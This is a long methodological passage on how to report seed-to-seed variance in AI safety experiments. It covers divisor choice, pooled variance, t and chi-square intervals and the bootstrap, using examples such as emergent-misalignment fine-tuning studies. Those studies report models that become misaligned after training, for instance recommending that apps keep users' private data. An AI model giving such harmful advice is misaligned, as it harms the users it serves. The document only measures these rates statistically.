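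Only the work by Garg and colleagues in this table raises the question of a divisor.

Some papers report a single rate with no spread. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four open models on advice that is sound in one setting but harmful in another. For example, a model trained on advice to preserve research data may go on to recommend that a mobile app keep its users' private data. Their main results give one misalignment rate for each combination of model, training data and test.

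This matters little for their largest effects. On questions about gender equality, the rate was between 0.6% and 3.4% before fine-tuning and between 29.2% and 51.1% afterwards, a rise far larger than any seed-to-seed spread described so far. But on questions about physical safety, the two Llama models' rates rose by at most 6.3 points, less than twice the standard deviation in the most variable case that Fraser and colleagues found. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different tests, but a reader would need the seed-to-seed spread from Bakman and colleagues' own experiment to judge the smaller effects.

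Even when researchers train several models, they may publish only the average score. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, a study of capability rather than safety, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can choose training data that improves a language model in five subjects, such as mathematics and medicine. They repeated the training with three seeds for two of their three agents, and their main results give the mean across seeds without a spread.

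The best checkpoints (saved copies of a model) gained 2.3 points on average with Anthropic's Claude Code and 0.6 points with OpenAI's Codex. Without a spread, readers can't tell whether the 0.6-point gain is larger than the variation between seeds. Wang and colleagues already had the scores needed to calculate the spread.

The newsletter post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that developers' error bars, including those from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, almost always show standard errors. The post is about evaluating AI systems and does not cover repeated training.

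Switching the divisor from n to n − 1 raises such a standard error by 0.1% if it comes from 500 test questions, but by 22% if it comes from three training runs. Readers therefore need to know whether the researchers counted questions or runs before they can judge whether the divisor matters.

### The NeurIPS checklist

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires authors to submit a checklist with their papers, and rejects without review any paper that lacks one. In item 7, which covers error bars, NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to state the source of variation (such as the initialization or the split between training and test data), how they calculated the error bars, any assumptions they made, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error.

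The item does not mention a divisor. An author who prints a formula, or names a library function and its settings, has still given the divisor. An author who writes only "standard deviation over three training seeds" has answered the main questions but has not given the divisor.

Authors may also answer "no" to the item if they explain why, and NeurIPS gives the amount of computation required as an example of an acceptable reason. A paper with a single training run can therefore comply with the checklist.

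In its guidelines, NeurIPS warns against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates. If three models comply with 0%, 1% and 8% of harmful requests, the mean is 3% and s is 4.4 points, so a bar showing "3 ± 4.4" would extend below zero. Dividing by n gives an s_n of 3.6 points, which would still put the lower end below zero.

### Recht's criticism and the replies

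Some researchers think such requirements do more harm than good. Recht (2025), in *metascience of pull requests*, argues that classical statistics, in which Recht includes significance tests and error bars, has guided machine learning poorly. In Recht's view, the field progressed largely without them, and requiring them would slow it down. Recht also considers systematic errors more important than sampling errors. The only requirement Recht supports is stronger norms of openness about code, data and models, because readers who can run the code and decide for themselves don't need pages of robustness checks.

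Recht was responding to Jessica Hullman, who had asked why some machine-learning researchers resist more thorough reporting of uncertainty. In the comments below her *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025), Hullman agrees that extra statistics can give a false appearance of rigour and that significance testing is not the answer. But papers often present a new method as generally better than earlier ones, and she asks what else would keep such claims in line with the evidence. She also complains that sometimes "you can't even tell what the stupid error bars represent".

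The statistician Andrew Gelman takes a position between them in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (2025). He calls the NeurIPS checklist a bureaucratic nightmare and criticizes its focus on statistical significance, but he does not accept that a bad checklist discredits statistics.

Recht's remedy works well for recovering a divisor. Santillana's published scores were enough to identify the divisor and expose a mistaken claim about the seeds, which a checklist answer would not have done. The jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues also supports Recht's point about systematic error, because auditing the automatic judge changed the average score by far more than the spread between their models.

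Openness helps less when the original team did only one training run, because readers would have to pay for more runs themselves to estimate the seed-to-seed spread.

Recht quotes and strongly agrees with a passage in which Gelman opposes restricting researchers for the sake of scientific progress but leaves room for rules made "for safety or public policy reasons". A requirement to report the spread of a safety score could fall within that exception, and so outside Recht's objection, if a company or regulator uses the score to decide whether a training procedure is acceptable.

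## Whether n − 1 should be the reporting rule

Statisticians do not agree that everyone should divide by n − 1. In a 2012 column for the IMS Bulletin, the magazine of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, Terence Speed concludes that theory produces at best a draw between n and n − 1. Dividing by n − 1 gives an unbiased estimate of the variance. For normal data, dividing by n gives the maximum likelihood estimate, the variance under which the observed scores would be most probable, and dividing by n + 1, which Speed also mentions, gives the smallest average squared error.

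A rule requiring n − 1 in safety papers would rest on four premises:

- Readers want to learn about runs that nobody has made yet.
- The runs in the paper can stand for those other runs.
- An estimate should be right on average.
- The bias from dividing by n is large enough to matter.

### Describing the runs or learning about others

Speed lists description versus inference among the distinctions that teachers feel obliged to draw when students ask about the divisor. Description covers only the data in hand, while inference uses the data to learn about something larger.

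For pure description, n is the right divisor. Suppose a company trains the three models that score 12%, 15% and 21%, deploys all three and assigns each user to one of them at random. The average squared distance between a user's model and the 16% mean is 14, so the standard deviation across users is 3.74 points. Dividing by n − 1 would give 4.58, which would be wrong here because the company isn't estimating anything from a sample.

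The description is incomplete if any model goes untested. Suppose the company serves ten models but can test only three, chosen at random. The corrected variance is then, on average, 10/9 of the variance across users. Multiplying the corrected variance of 21 by 9/10 gives 18.9, or a standard deviation of 4.35 points, which is much closer to the corrected figure than to the uncorrected one.

Safety papers rarely just describe their own runs. A paper that presents a training method as safe makes a claim about models that other people will train with it. Someone who plans to use the method may want to know how far the next model's score will land from the reported mean. That distance is larger than σ suggests, because the reported mean is itself uncertain. The next score varies around the true mean with variance σ², and the sample mean varies around it with variance σ²/n, so the squared distance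 between them averages σ²(1 + 1/n). For the three invented runs, the estimate is 21 × 4/3 = 28, which has a square root of 5.29 points. The standard deviation computed with n − 1, 4.58 points, understates this distance, and the one computed with n, 3.74 points, understates it more.

### When the runs are a poor sample

If the runs are positively correlated or the team has dropped the worst one, s² is too low on average even with the n − 1 correction. This is not a reason to divide by n, which would lower the estimate further.

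Dividing by n can accidentally offset something that inflates s², such as evaluation noise when a team wants the variance due to training alone. With three runs, it would cancel the inflation exactly if noise made up one-third of the total variance. But a team would have to know the size of the noise to rely on this, and it could then subtract the noise directly.

### Right on average or close to the truth

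In *The Kids are Alright* (2015), Rosenthal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, challenged the preference for unbiased estimators. Rosenthal judges an estimator by its *mean squared error*, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value over repeated samples. This equals the squared bias plus the variance, so accepting a little bias reduces the error if the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises.

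In Rosenthal's example, the true value is 8 and an estimator gives 6 or 10 with equal chance. It is unbiased and has a mean squared error of 4. Multiplying every estimate by 0.95 gives 5.7 or 9.5. These estimates are too low on average, but their mean squared error is only 3.77.

A larger divisor shrinks a variance estimate in the same way. For n independent normal scores, dividing the sum of squared residuals by a number a gives

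mean squared error = σ⁴ × [(n² − 1)/a² − 2(n − 1)/a + 1]

With three runs and normally distributed scores, the mean squared error of the variance estimate is 1.00σ⁴ for n − 1, 0.56σ⁴ for n and 0.50σ⁴ for n + 1. The divisor n + 1 gives the smallest error at every sample size, but the differences shrink as runs are added. With ten runs, the errors are 0.22σ⁴, 0.19σ⁴ and 0.18σ⁴. Rosenthal still picks n for teaching because students easily understand an ordinary average.

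Mukhopadhyay's 2016 letter to the IMS Bulletin was the published reply to Rosenthal, and it gives a degrees-of-freedom explanation. Mukhopadhyay calls Rosenthal's piece persuasive and does not dispute the calculation, but objects that the argument fails to convince first-year students, who have never heard of mean squared error. That matters for teaching, but it gives researchers no reason to ignore Rosenthal's result.

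A better reply is that mean squared error is a poor way to judge variance estimates, because it favors estimates that are too small. An underestimate can never be wrong by more than σ², while an overestimate can be wrong by any amount, and squaring gives large errors extra weight. For example, an estimator that ignores the data and always gives zero is always wrong by σ², so its mean squared error is σ⁴. The corrected variance has the same mean squared error with three runs, and twice as much with two.

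The best divisor under this criterion also depends on the distribution. Rosenthal's general formula includes the *excess kurtosis*, γ, which is zero for a normal distribution and large when rare extreme values account for much of the variance. Minimising it gives a best divisor of n + 1 + γ(n − 1)/n. For three runs of the procedure that fails badly with one seed in ten, γ is 5.1 and the best divisor is 7.4. For the procedure that scores 10% or 30% with equal chance, γ is −2 and the best divisor is 2.7. A researcher cannot tell from three scores which case applies, but the corrected variance is unbiased in both.

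### Which errors should count most

Papers report standard deviations, for which Rosenthal's advantage nearly disappears. With three normal scores, the mean squared error of the standard deviation is 0.228σ² for n − 1, 0.219σ² for n, and 0.247σ² for n + 1. The error is smallest with a divisor of about 2.55, roughly halfway between n − 1 and n. Taking the square root compresses large overestimates, which were the main reason to shrink the variance estimate.

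Another approach is to judge an estimate by its ratio to the true value. Calling a variance of 4 a variance of 1 is then as bad as calling 400 a variance of 100. *Stein's loss*, named after the statistician Charles Stein, works this way. If r is the estimated variance divided by the true variance, the loss is

r − ln r − 1

The loss is zero when r is 1 and grows without limit as r approaches zero or infinity, so the estimator that always gives zero now has infinite loss.

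The sum of squared residuals averages (n − 1)σ², so dividing it by a makes r average (n − 1)/a. The divisor also adds ln a to the average of −ln r, and no other part of the loss depends on it. The best divisor therefore minimises (n − 1)/a + ln a, which gives a = n − 1. This result does not require normally distributed scores, but the average of ln r must be finite, which rules out procedures that often give identical scores.

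The table compares the divisors for three independent normal scores.

| Divisor | Mean squared error of the variance | Mean squared error of the standard deviation | Average Stein's loss | Chance that the estimate is too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n − 1 | 1.00σ⁴ | 0.228σ² | 0.58 | 63% |
| n | 0.56σ⁴ | 0.219σ² | 0.65 | 78% |
| n + 1 | 0.50σ⁴ | 0.247σ² | 0.77 | 86% |

Stein's loss is also asymmetric. It is 0.31 when the estimate is twice the true variance (r = 2) and 0.19 when it is half (r = 0.5). The squared logarithm of r gives both errors the same loss, and under it the best divisor for three normal scores is only 1.12. With that divisor, the estimated standard deviation of the invented runs would be 6.1 points.

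The choice of loss should depend on what happens when the estimate is wrong. If a safety team overstates the seed-to-seed spread, it may pay for unnecessary runs or reject a sound procedure. Understating the spread is worse in many settings, because the team may approve a procedure that later produces a much more harmful model than any it tested.

The choice between n − 1 and n depends on how heavily understating the spread is penalized relative to overstating it. Suppose the penalty is one unit for each point by which the standard deviation is too high and k units for each point by which it is too low. With three normal scores, s, which divides by n − 1, is too high by 0.139σ on average, counting underestimates as zero, and too low by 0.253σ, counting overestimates as zero. For s_n, which divides by n, the figures are 0.060σ and 0.337σ. The expected penalties are equal when k is about 0.95,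 so n − 1 is the better divisor whenever understating the spread is penalized at least as much as overstating it. If understating is penalized twice as much, dividing by n raises the expected penalty by 14%, and the ideal divisor is about 1.6, smaller than both n − 1 = 2 and n = 3.

These calculations make n − 1 a reasonable choice for safety work, but not the only correct one. A regulator who mainly wants to avoid underestimating the spread would want a larger figure than s. Someone choosing between two harmless formatting methods might reasonably accept s_n.

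### Small beside sampling error

Even if being right on average is desirable, the bias may be too small to bother with, as Simpson (2021) argues in *(n-1)-sane in the membrane*. Simpson simulated 100,000 samples of ten normal values and divided each sample's mean by its standard deviation, calculated once with n and once with n − 1. The two sets of results were almost indistinguishable when plotted against each other. Simpson thinks it makes little sense to teach students to distrust differences smaller than the sampling error and then insist on a correction that is much smaller still, and adds that analyses usually have larger biases than this one.

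Simpson compares the bias of the uncorrected variance, σ²/n, with σ/√n, but σ/√n is the standard error of a mean. The right comparison is with the standard error of the uncorrected variance, which is σ²√(2(n − 1))/n for normal scores. With ten values, the bias is 0.10σ² and the standard error is 0.42σ², so this comparison supports Simpson more strongly than the original one.

With three runs, the bias from dividing by n is 0.33σ² and the sampling error is 0.67σ². The bias is no longer trivial, but chance still affects any single estimate more. If a paper reports one standard deviation from three runs, readers should not trust a conclusion that depends on the divisor.

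Combining many small groups of runs reduces chance error but leaves the bias unchanged. The table gives both for the uncorrected variance, in units of σ².

| Runs per group | Bias | Sampling error, one group | Sampling error, ten groups combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| 3 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 10 | −0.10 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

If each group's variance is calculated by dividing by n, the average over ten groups of two runs has a bias more than twice its sampling error. Using a hundred groups would shrink the sampling error, but the average would still centre on half the true variance.

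### Pooling small groups of runs

Researchers who have a few runs of each of several procedures can estimate a single *pooled variance*. They subtract each group's mean from its scores, square the differences, add up the squares across all groups, and divide by the total degrees of freedom, which is the sum of each group's number of runs minus one. The groups may have different means, but the method assumes they share the same true variance.

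Suppose a second invented procedure has two runs, at 30% and 36%. The residuals are −3 and +3, so their squares sum to 18. Adding the 42 from the first three runs gives 60. The first procedure contributes two degrees of freedom and the second contributes one, so the pooled variance is 60/3 = 20 and the standard deviation is 4.47 points. Dividing 60 by five, the number of runs, would give a standard deviation of 3.46 points.

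Pooling also weakens Rosenthal's objection. For normal scores in pairs, dividing by the number of runs and dividing by the degrees of freedom give equal mean squared errors when there are six pairs. With seven or more, dividing by the degrees of freedom gives the smaller error. For groups of three runs, the errors are equal at five groups. The best divisor by Rosenthal's criterion is still slightly larger, at the total degrees of freedom plus two, but with many groups that divisor is far closer to the degrees of freedom than to the number of runs.

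### Eleven models with two seeds each

Schreiber and Goldstein report results for two seeds, labelled 100 and 200, for 11 of their 12 open models. Each result is a *misalignment gap*, which is the model's alignment score on a ten-point scale after fine-tuning on secure code minus its score after fine-tuning on insecure code. For each pair of results, the squared residuals from their mean sum to half the squared difference between the two values.

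| Model | Gap, seed 100 | Gap, seed 200 | Difference between seeds | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 1.36 | 0.925 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 0.19 | 0.018 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | 1.07 | 0.572 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | 0.95 | 0.451 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.218 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 | −0.37 | 0.70 | 0.245 |
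| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.157 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.029 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.46 | −0.48 | 0.98 | 0.480 |
| **Total** | | | | **3.097** |

Each pair has one degree of freedom, so the pooled variance is 3.097/11 = 0.28 and the standard deviation is 0.53 points. Dividing by 22, the number of results, gives 0.38 points, which is 29% lower. With 11 degrees of freedom, the random error of the pooled standard deviation is about 21%, so the choice of divisor now changes the estimate by more than its random error.

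Dividing by 22 instead of the correct 11 could also change a conclusion. Suppose someone uses the pooled standard deviation to judge a model tested with only one seed, whose misalignment gap is 1.00. With 11 degrees of freedom, a single result must be about 2.2 standard deviations from zero to be significant at the 5% level. The gap is 1.9 standard deviations from zero if the divisor is 11, which is not significant, but 2.7 if it is 22, which is.

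Schreiber and Goldstein do not explain what their seeds control, so it is unclear what the 0.53 points measure. If the seeds affected the fine-tuning, the figure includes training variability. If they affected only how finished models generated answers, the figure is evaluation noise and does not measure how much retraining changes a model.

Each gap also involves two fine-tuned models, the secure version and the insecure one. If their scores vary independently and equally, a single model's score has half the variance of the gap, which gives a standard deviation of 0.38 points. Using the wrong divisor also halves the variance and gives the same figure, so a reader could easily confuse the two calculations.

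The published p-values suggest that evaluation noise is large. Schreiber and Goldstein compared the secure and insecure versions with t-tests, so we can calculate a gap's standard error from the gap and its p-value. For GPT-OSS-20B, a gap of −1.46 with a p-value of 0.151 implies a standard error of about 1 point. Scores run from 0 to 10, so the standard error could not have exceeded 0.27 if all 720 planned answers per version had been included. Schreiber and Goldstein left out some answers classified as code, which probably removed most of this model's answers.

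Nine of the models have at least one p-value precise enough for this calculation. Their noise variance averages about 0.30, compared with a pooled variance between seeds of 0.24. The noise figure is probably too high for this purpose because it includes differences between prompts, which largely cancel when both seeds use the same prompts. Even so, noise could account for most, and possibly all, of the variation between seeds.

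The differences between seeds range from 0.04 to 1.36 points, a spread that chance could easily produce even if the models had equal variances. If all 11 models had normally distributed scores with a true standard deviation of 0.53 points, the smallest difference would be 0.04 or less about 38% of the time, and the largest would be 1.36 or more about 55% of the time. The standard errors, which range from about 0.17 to 1.07, are better evidence that the variances are unequal. The 0.53 figure is therefore an average over unlike models and may be far off for any particular one.

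### Lending a spread to single runs

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses pooling to fill a gap in a published safety experiment. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. One question was whether training on all four together makes the model more misaligned than adding the weight changes from four separate fine-tunes, with the total amount of data held fixed.

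Nadaf measured how much each model's log-probability of giving misaligned answers rose above the original model's. It rose by 128.2 nats (units of natural logarithm) for the model trained on the mixture and 115.6 for the one built by adding weight changes, a difference of 12.6. Resampling the test prompts shows how much this difference might change with other prompts, but not how much it might change if Nadaf retrained the models. Estimating that requires more than one seed per training condition, and most conditions had only one.

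Six conditions had two or three seeds. Nadaf pooled their variation into a standard deviation of 0.21 nats, assumed that the single-seed conditions vary by the same amount, and added the resulting variance when calculating the interval for the difference. The interval runs from 9.3 to 16.0 nats.

The six conditions contain 13 runs, which leaves seven degrees of freedom. Nadaf's description of the pooling does not give the divisor. If it was 13, the corrected standard deviation would be 0.28 nats instead of 0.21, which would hardly change an interval nearly 7 nats wide.

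Assuming equal variation is riskier than choosing a divisor. Five of the six repeated conditions were mixtures of several kinds of data, while the separate fine-tunes in the comparison used one kind each. Training on a mixture might well give steadier results. The risk is small for this effect, because the borrowed standard deviation would have to be more than ten times too low before retraining could explain a difference of 12.6 nats. A study with a smaller effect would need repeated runs of the conditions it compares.

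The pooled figure also applies to only one measurement. The same method gave 0.33 nats for the log-probability of well-aligned answers, which is 50% more. Applying either figure to a rate of harmful responses would be a mistake.

### Planning the next experiment

Underestimating the spread can also lead researchers to plan too few runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, examined this problem in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error. They advise researchers to run a small pilot study, estimate the spread from it and calculate how many seeds they need to detect a difference of a given size.

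In one example, two methods differ by 0.9 true standard deviations, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the correct spread, they calculate that they need 17 seeds per method. If their estimate of the spread is 40% too low, they calculate that they need only seven, and would detect the difference less than half the time.

Bessel's correction would not have prevented this, because Colas and colleagues already divide by n − 1. With five seeds, their estimates of the standard deviation are about 6% too low on average. The 40% is that bias plus one standard deviation of sampling error. Since the required number of seeds is roughly proportional to the variance, an average pilot would lead to about 15 seeds with n − 1 and about 12 with n. Dividing by n therefore lowers the number of seeds by about three on average, compared with ten for an unlucky pilot.

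Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 seeds in the pilot and more seeds in the main experiment than the calculation gives. Few safety teams could afford that for a large language model, so they may plan better with a pooled variance from earlier, closely related experiments than with a new three-run pilot. The degrees of freedom are essential for pooling because such experiments typically have only two or three runs each.

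### A convention that readers can convert

The strongest reason to make n − 1 the default is that later users can combine corrected variances without accumulating bias. They can average them, weighting each by its degrees of freedom, or subtract an estimate of evaluation noise. Ordinary t-tests and confidence intervals also use this divisor. None of this makes the corrected figure from one group of three runs more accurate than the uncorrected one.

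Readers who disagree with the rule can easily convert s to a divisor of n or n + 1 if they know the number of runs and the divisor used. Software defaults differ, so a paper has to state its divisor even if it follows the rule. A sensible rule would therefore require n − 1 for any claim about a training procedure, and allow n, clearly labelled, when the claim covers only the models tested.

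## What to report from two to ten runs

A team that follows this rule reports an s of 4.58 points for runs that scored 12%, 15% and 21%. This estimates how much scores vary from run to run. Readers may also want to know where the procedure's average lies, how far off the 4.58 could be, or what score to expect if they run the procedure themselves, and each of these questions needs a different figure.

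| Figure | Question | Result for the three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every run's score | What did each run produce? | 12%, 15%, 21% |
| s, with n and the divisor | How far do runs typically land from the procedure's average? | 4.58 points (n = 3, divisor 2) |
| t interval for the mean | Where might the true mean lie? | 4.6% to 27.4% |
| Chi-square interval for σ | How large might the true spread be? | 2.4 to 28.8 points |
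| Prediction interval | Where might the next run land? | 16 ± 22.8 points |

The three intervals have a confidence level of 95% and assume independent, normally distributed scores.

### Listing the scores

The list of scores takes the least work and loses nothing. Readers can calculate every other row of the table from it.

*MLToolBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that develop machine-learning models, contains a good example. The researchers repeated the last stage of training with seeds 42, 1337 and 2026. For the simpler of their two training methods, they report success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%, with the mean and sample standard deviation, 47.9 ± 1.0. They state that the seed changed the task order and the sampling of the agent's attempts, that every run started from the same model, and that they did not use test results to choose a seed or checkpoint.

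They also report that every run of their own method beat every run of the simpler one. If the two methods were equally good, all three runs of one would beat all three runs of the other by chance 10% of the time, counting a win by either method, so complete separation is modest evidence at this sample size. The size of the gap is much better evidence. On tasks like those in training, the gap was 20.8 points, and the simpler method's standard deviation was 1.0.

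### Three intervals from three runs

The 95% t interval for the mean is x̄ ± t × s/√n, where t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs, t is 4.30, so a standard error of 2.65 points gives an interval of 16% ± 11.4 points. If many teams repeated the experiment, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true mean.

The interval for σ comes from the sum of squared residuals divided by σ², which follows a chi-square distribution. With two degrees of freedom, the chance that a chi-square variable exceeds c is e^(−c/2), so 95% of its values lie between 0.0506 and 7.38. Dividing the sum of squares, 42, by each limit and taking the square root gives an interval from 2.4 to 28.8 points. The choice between n and n − 1 doesn't affect this interval, because the calculation starts from the sum of squares.

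For the prediction interval, the team multiplies 4.30 by 5.29 points, the estimated typical distance between the next score and the sample mean. The interval runs from −6.8% to 38.8%. No model can comply with a negative share of requests, so a normal distribution cannot be quite right for these scores. The other two intervals also assume a normal distribution, but the problem is harder to notice there because their limits look plausible. Cutting the prediction interval off at zero would make the problem harder to notice without fixing it.

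A simpler prediction for the next run does not assume a normal distribution. If all the runs come independently from the same procedure and ties are negligible, the next score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it falls between the lowest and highest of the first n with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). That probability is 50% for three runs, 67% for the five-seed bands that Fraser and colleagues plot, and 82% for ten runs. Reaching 95% would take 39 runs.

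The intervals shrink quickly over the first few runs. The table gives them as multiples of whatever s a team observes.

| Runs | t multiplier | Interval for the mean | Interval for the next run | Interval for σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | ± 8.98s | ± 15.6s | 0.45s to 31.9s |
| 3 | 4.30 | ± 2.48s | ± 4.97s | 0.52s to 6.28s |
| 5 | 2.78 | ± 1.24s | ± 3.04s | 0.60s to 2.87s |
| 10 | 2.26 | ± 0.72s | ± 2.37s | 0.69s to 1.83s |

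With two runs, the intervals are too wide to be very useful. If the team had only the runs at 12% and 15%, its interval for the mean would be −5.6% to 32.6%. In that case, the team should report only the two scores.

### The multiplier matters more than the divisor

The t multiplier for a 95% interval is larger than 1.96 because s may be much too small by chance. Many researchers use 1.96 whatever the number of runs, but that value comes from the normal distribution and would be right if they knew σ.

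For three runs, one can check the consequences by hand. The t distribution with two degrees of freedom has the density (2 + t²)^(−3/2). Integrating it from −x to x gives

P(|T| below x) = x/√(2 + x²)

With three runs, setting x to 4.30 gives 95% coverage, and setting it to 1.96 gives 81%. Dividing by n instead of n − 1 multiplies the interval's width by √(2/3), the same as multiplying x by 0.816. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean for this and other sample sizes.

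| Runs | t multiplier, s | t multiplier, s_n | 1.96, s | 1.96, s_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 92.9% | 70% | 60% |
| 3 | 95% | 92.8% | 81% | 75% |
| 5 | 95% | 93.2% | 88% | 85% |
| 10 | 95% | 94.0% | 92% | 90% |

With three runs, dividing by n instead of n − 1 lowers the coverage of a 95% confidence interval by about 2 percentage points, while multiplying by 1.96 instead of the t value lowers it by 14. A team that applies Bessel's correction but still multiplies by 1.96 fixes the smaller error and leaves the larger one in place.

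Error bars without a multiplier are even weaker. With three runs, the interval 16 ± 2.65, one standard error either side of the mean, contains the true mean 58% of the time, while readers used to large samples would expect 68%. The interval 16 ± 4.58, one standard deviation either side, contains the next run's score 52% of the time. Dividing by n instead of n − 1 narrows that interval and lowers the figure to 45%.

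Teaching materials give different advice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the normal-approximation interval for scores from independent seeds and adds that bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the data, are often more robust. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends the t multiplier for small samples of roughly normal data and treats ten seeds as a practical minimum. The University of Edinburgh notes call Bessel's correction a small detail, but a footnote warns that anyone with so few measurements that the divisor matters needs more careful statistics than the notes provide.

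Even with the correct multiplier, an interval can be too narrow if the runs happen to agree. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement-learning agents that must earn rewards while limiting a safety cost, compared intervals from 3 and 20 seeds. On two tasks the interval was wider with 20, because the first three runs had agreed by chance and the next 17 differed from them. For a single procedure with normally distributed scores, going from three runs to twenty widens a t interval about 3% of the time and an interval built with 1.96 about 13% of the time.

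### Why resampling three runs does not help

The *bootstrap* seems to avoid the normal assumption. A researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the observed scores, allowing repeats, calculates its mean, and does this thousands of times. The spread of those means estimates the uncertainty.

Drawing three scores from three with replacement can happen in 27 ordered ways, but gives only ten distinct resamples if order does not matter. For the invented runs, those ten resamples have nine different means.

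| Mean of the resample | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to draw it, out of 27 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The variance of these means is 126/27, or 4.67, and its square root is 2.16 points. That equals s_n/√3, the standard error with the uncorrected divisor, while s/√3 is 2.65. The match is exact for every sample. Resampling treats the observed scores as the whole population, so it divides by n even if the researcher never writes down a divisor. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) calls the effect "narrowness bias".

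The usual 95% bootstrap interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled means. Here the lowest possible mean, 12%, has a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%, and so does the highest, 21%. Both probabilities exceed 2.5%, so the interval is 12% to 21%, the range of the data, with a thousand resamples or a million. For three normally distributed scores, the range contains the true mean 75% of the time, since it misses only when all three scores fall on the same side of the mean.

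To measure false alarms on real training runs, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one reinforcement-learning algorithm, repeatedly split random subsets into two groups, and tested whether the groups differed. Both groups came from the same algorithm, so every significant result was a false alarm. With few seeds, the bootstrap gave false alarms about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances, stayed closer to 5%, though somewhat above it. Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

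Krishnamachari prefers the bootstrap for most engineering data, but below about eight runs recommends the t interval if its assumptions are reasonable, because the bootstrap percentile interval becomes too narrow. If those assumptions are not reasonable, Krishnamachari writes, no method will make the analysis reliable. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* suggests that it may be better to assume a distribution for the very smallest samples. Three scores contain almost no information about the tails, so a 95% interval has to rely on information from outside the sample.

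### Combining a few runs with many test cases

The bootstrap works much better on test cases, which usually number in the hundreds. In *When Stillness Looks Fake*, Cascone, Cascone and colleagues (2026) use it only for the uncertainty that comes from test cases. They found that most of the fake-video detectors they studied rate genuine footage of a person as more suspicious when the person is silent.

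To find out why, they retrained one detector on fake videos with either well-preserved or reduced mouth movement, using three seeds per condition. The detector gave a silent clip a higher "fake" score than a speaking clip of the same person 79.5% of the time after training on fakes with reduced movement, and 70.2% of the time after training on fakes with well-preserved movement. Chance is 50%.

For the uncertainty of such a difference, Cascone and colleagues add two variances:

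squared standard error = bootstrap variance over participants + s²/3

The interval uses a t distribution with two degrees of freedom. It has to include both the spread between seeds and the bootstrap term, because the first largely misses variation from the choice of participants and the second misses variation from retraining. For the difference of 9.3 points, the interval runs from 3.6 to 15.0.

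Here too, the choice of multiplier affects the margin more than the choice of divisor. Dividing by n instead of n − 1 would have reduced the margin from 5.7 points to 4.7 if all the variance came from the seeds, and by less otherwise. Using 1.96 as the multiplier would have reduced it to 2.6. The published margin is probably wider than necessary, because two degrees of freedom suit the seeds but not the hundreds of participants. With only three runs, it is sensible to err toward a margin that is too wide.

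*Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of models trained on long-term records from participants and households, resamples participants and its five seeds together. This includes both sources of variation, but resampling the seeds implicitly divides by 5 instead of 4, so the seed part of the variance is 20% too small on average. With three seeds it would be 33% too small.

The study uses agreement between seeds only as a consistency check. If two conditions do not differ, the difference between their scores will still have the same sign in all five seeds 6.25% of the time, so a two-sided test that counts only signs cannot reach the 5% level with five seeds.

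Safety teams can use Cascone and colleagues' method, resampling prompts instead of participants. Suppose this gives the invented mean of 16% a standard error of 2 points. The total variance is then 2² + 7 = 11, and the t interval widens from 4.6–27.4% to 1.7–30.3%. If groups of prompts share a template, the team should resample whole groups.

### Scores near 0% or 100%

Scores close to a limit have little room to vary in one direction, so a small standard deviation can make a procedure look more stable than it is. Suppose a second invented procedure produces harmful-response rates of 0.5%, 1% and 3%. Its s is 1.3 points, much smaller than the 4.58 points for the runs at 12%, 15% and 21%. Yet its worst model complies six times as often as its best, compared with 1.75 times for those runs. For someone deploying the model to millions of users, the second procedure may well be less predictable.

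A common remedy is to work with *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the rate divided by one minus the rate. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so an interval calculated in log-odds always converts back to a rate between 0% and 100%. In log-odds, s is 0.34 for the first procedure and 0.92 for the second, whereas the first had the larger s when it was calculated from the rates.

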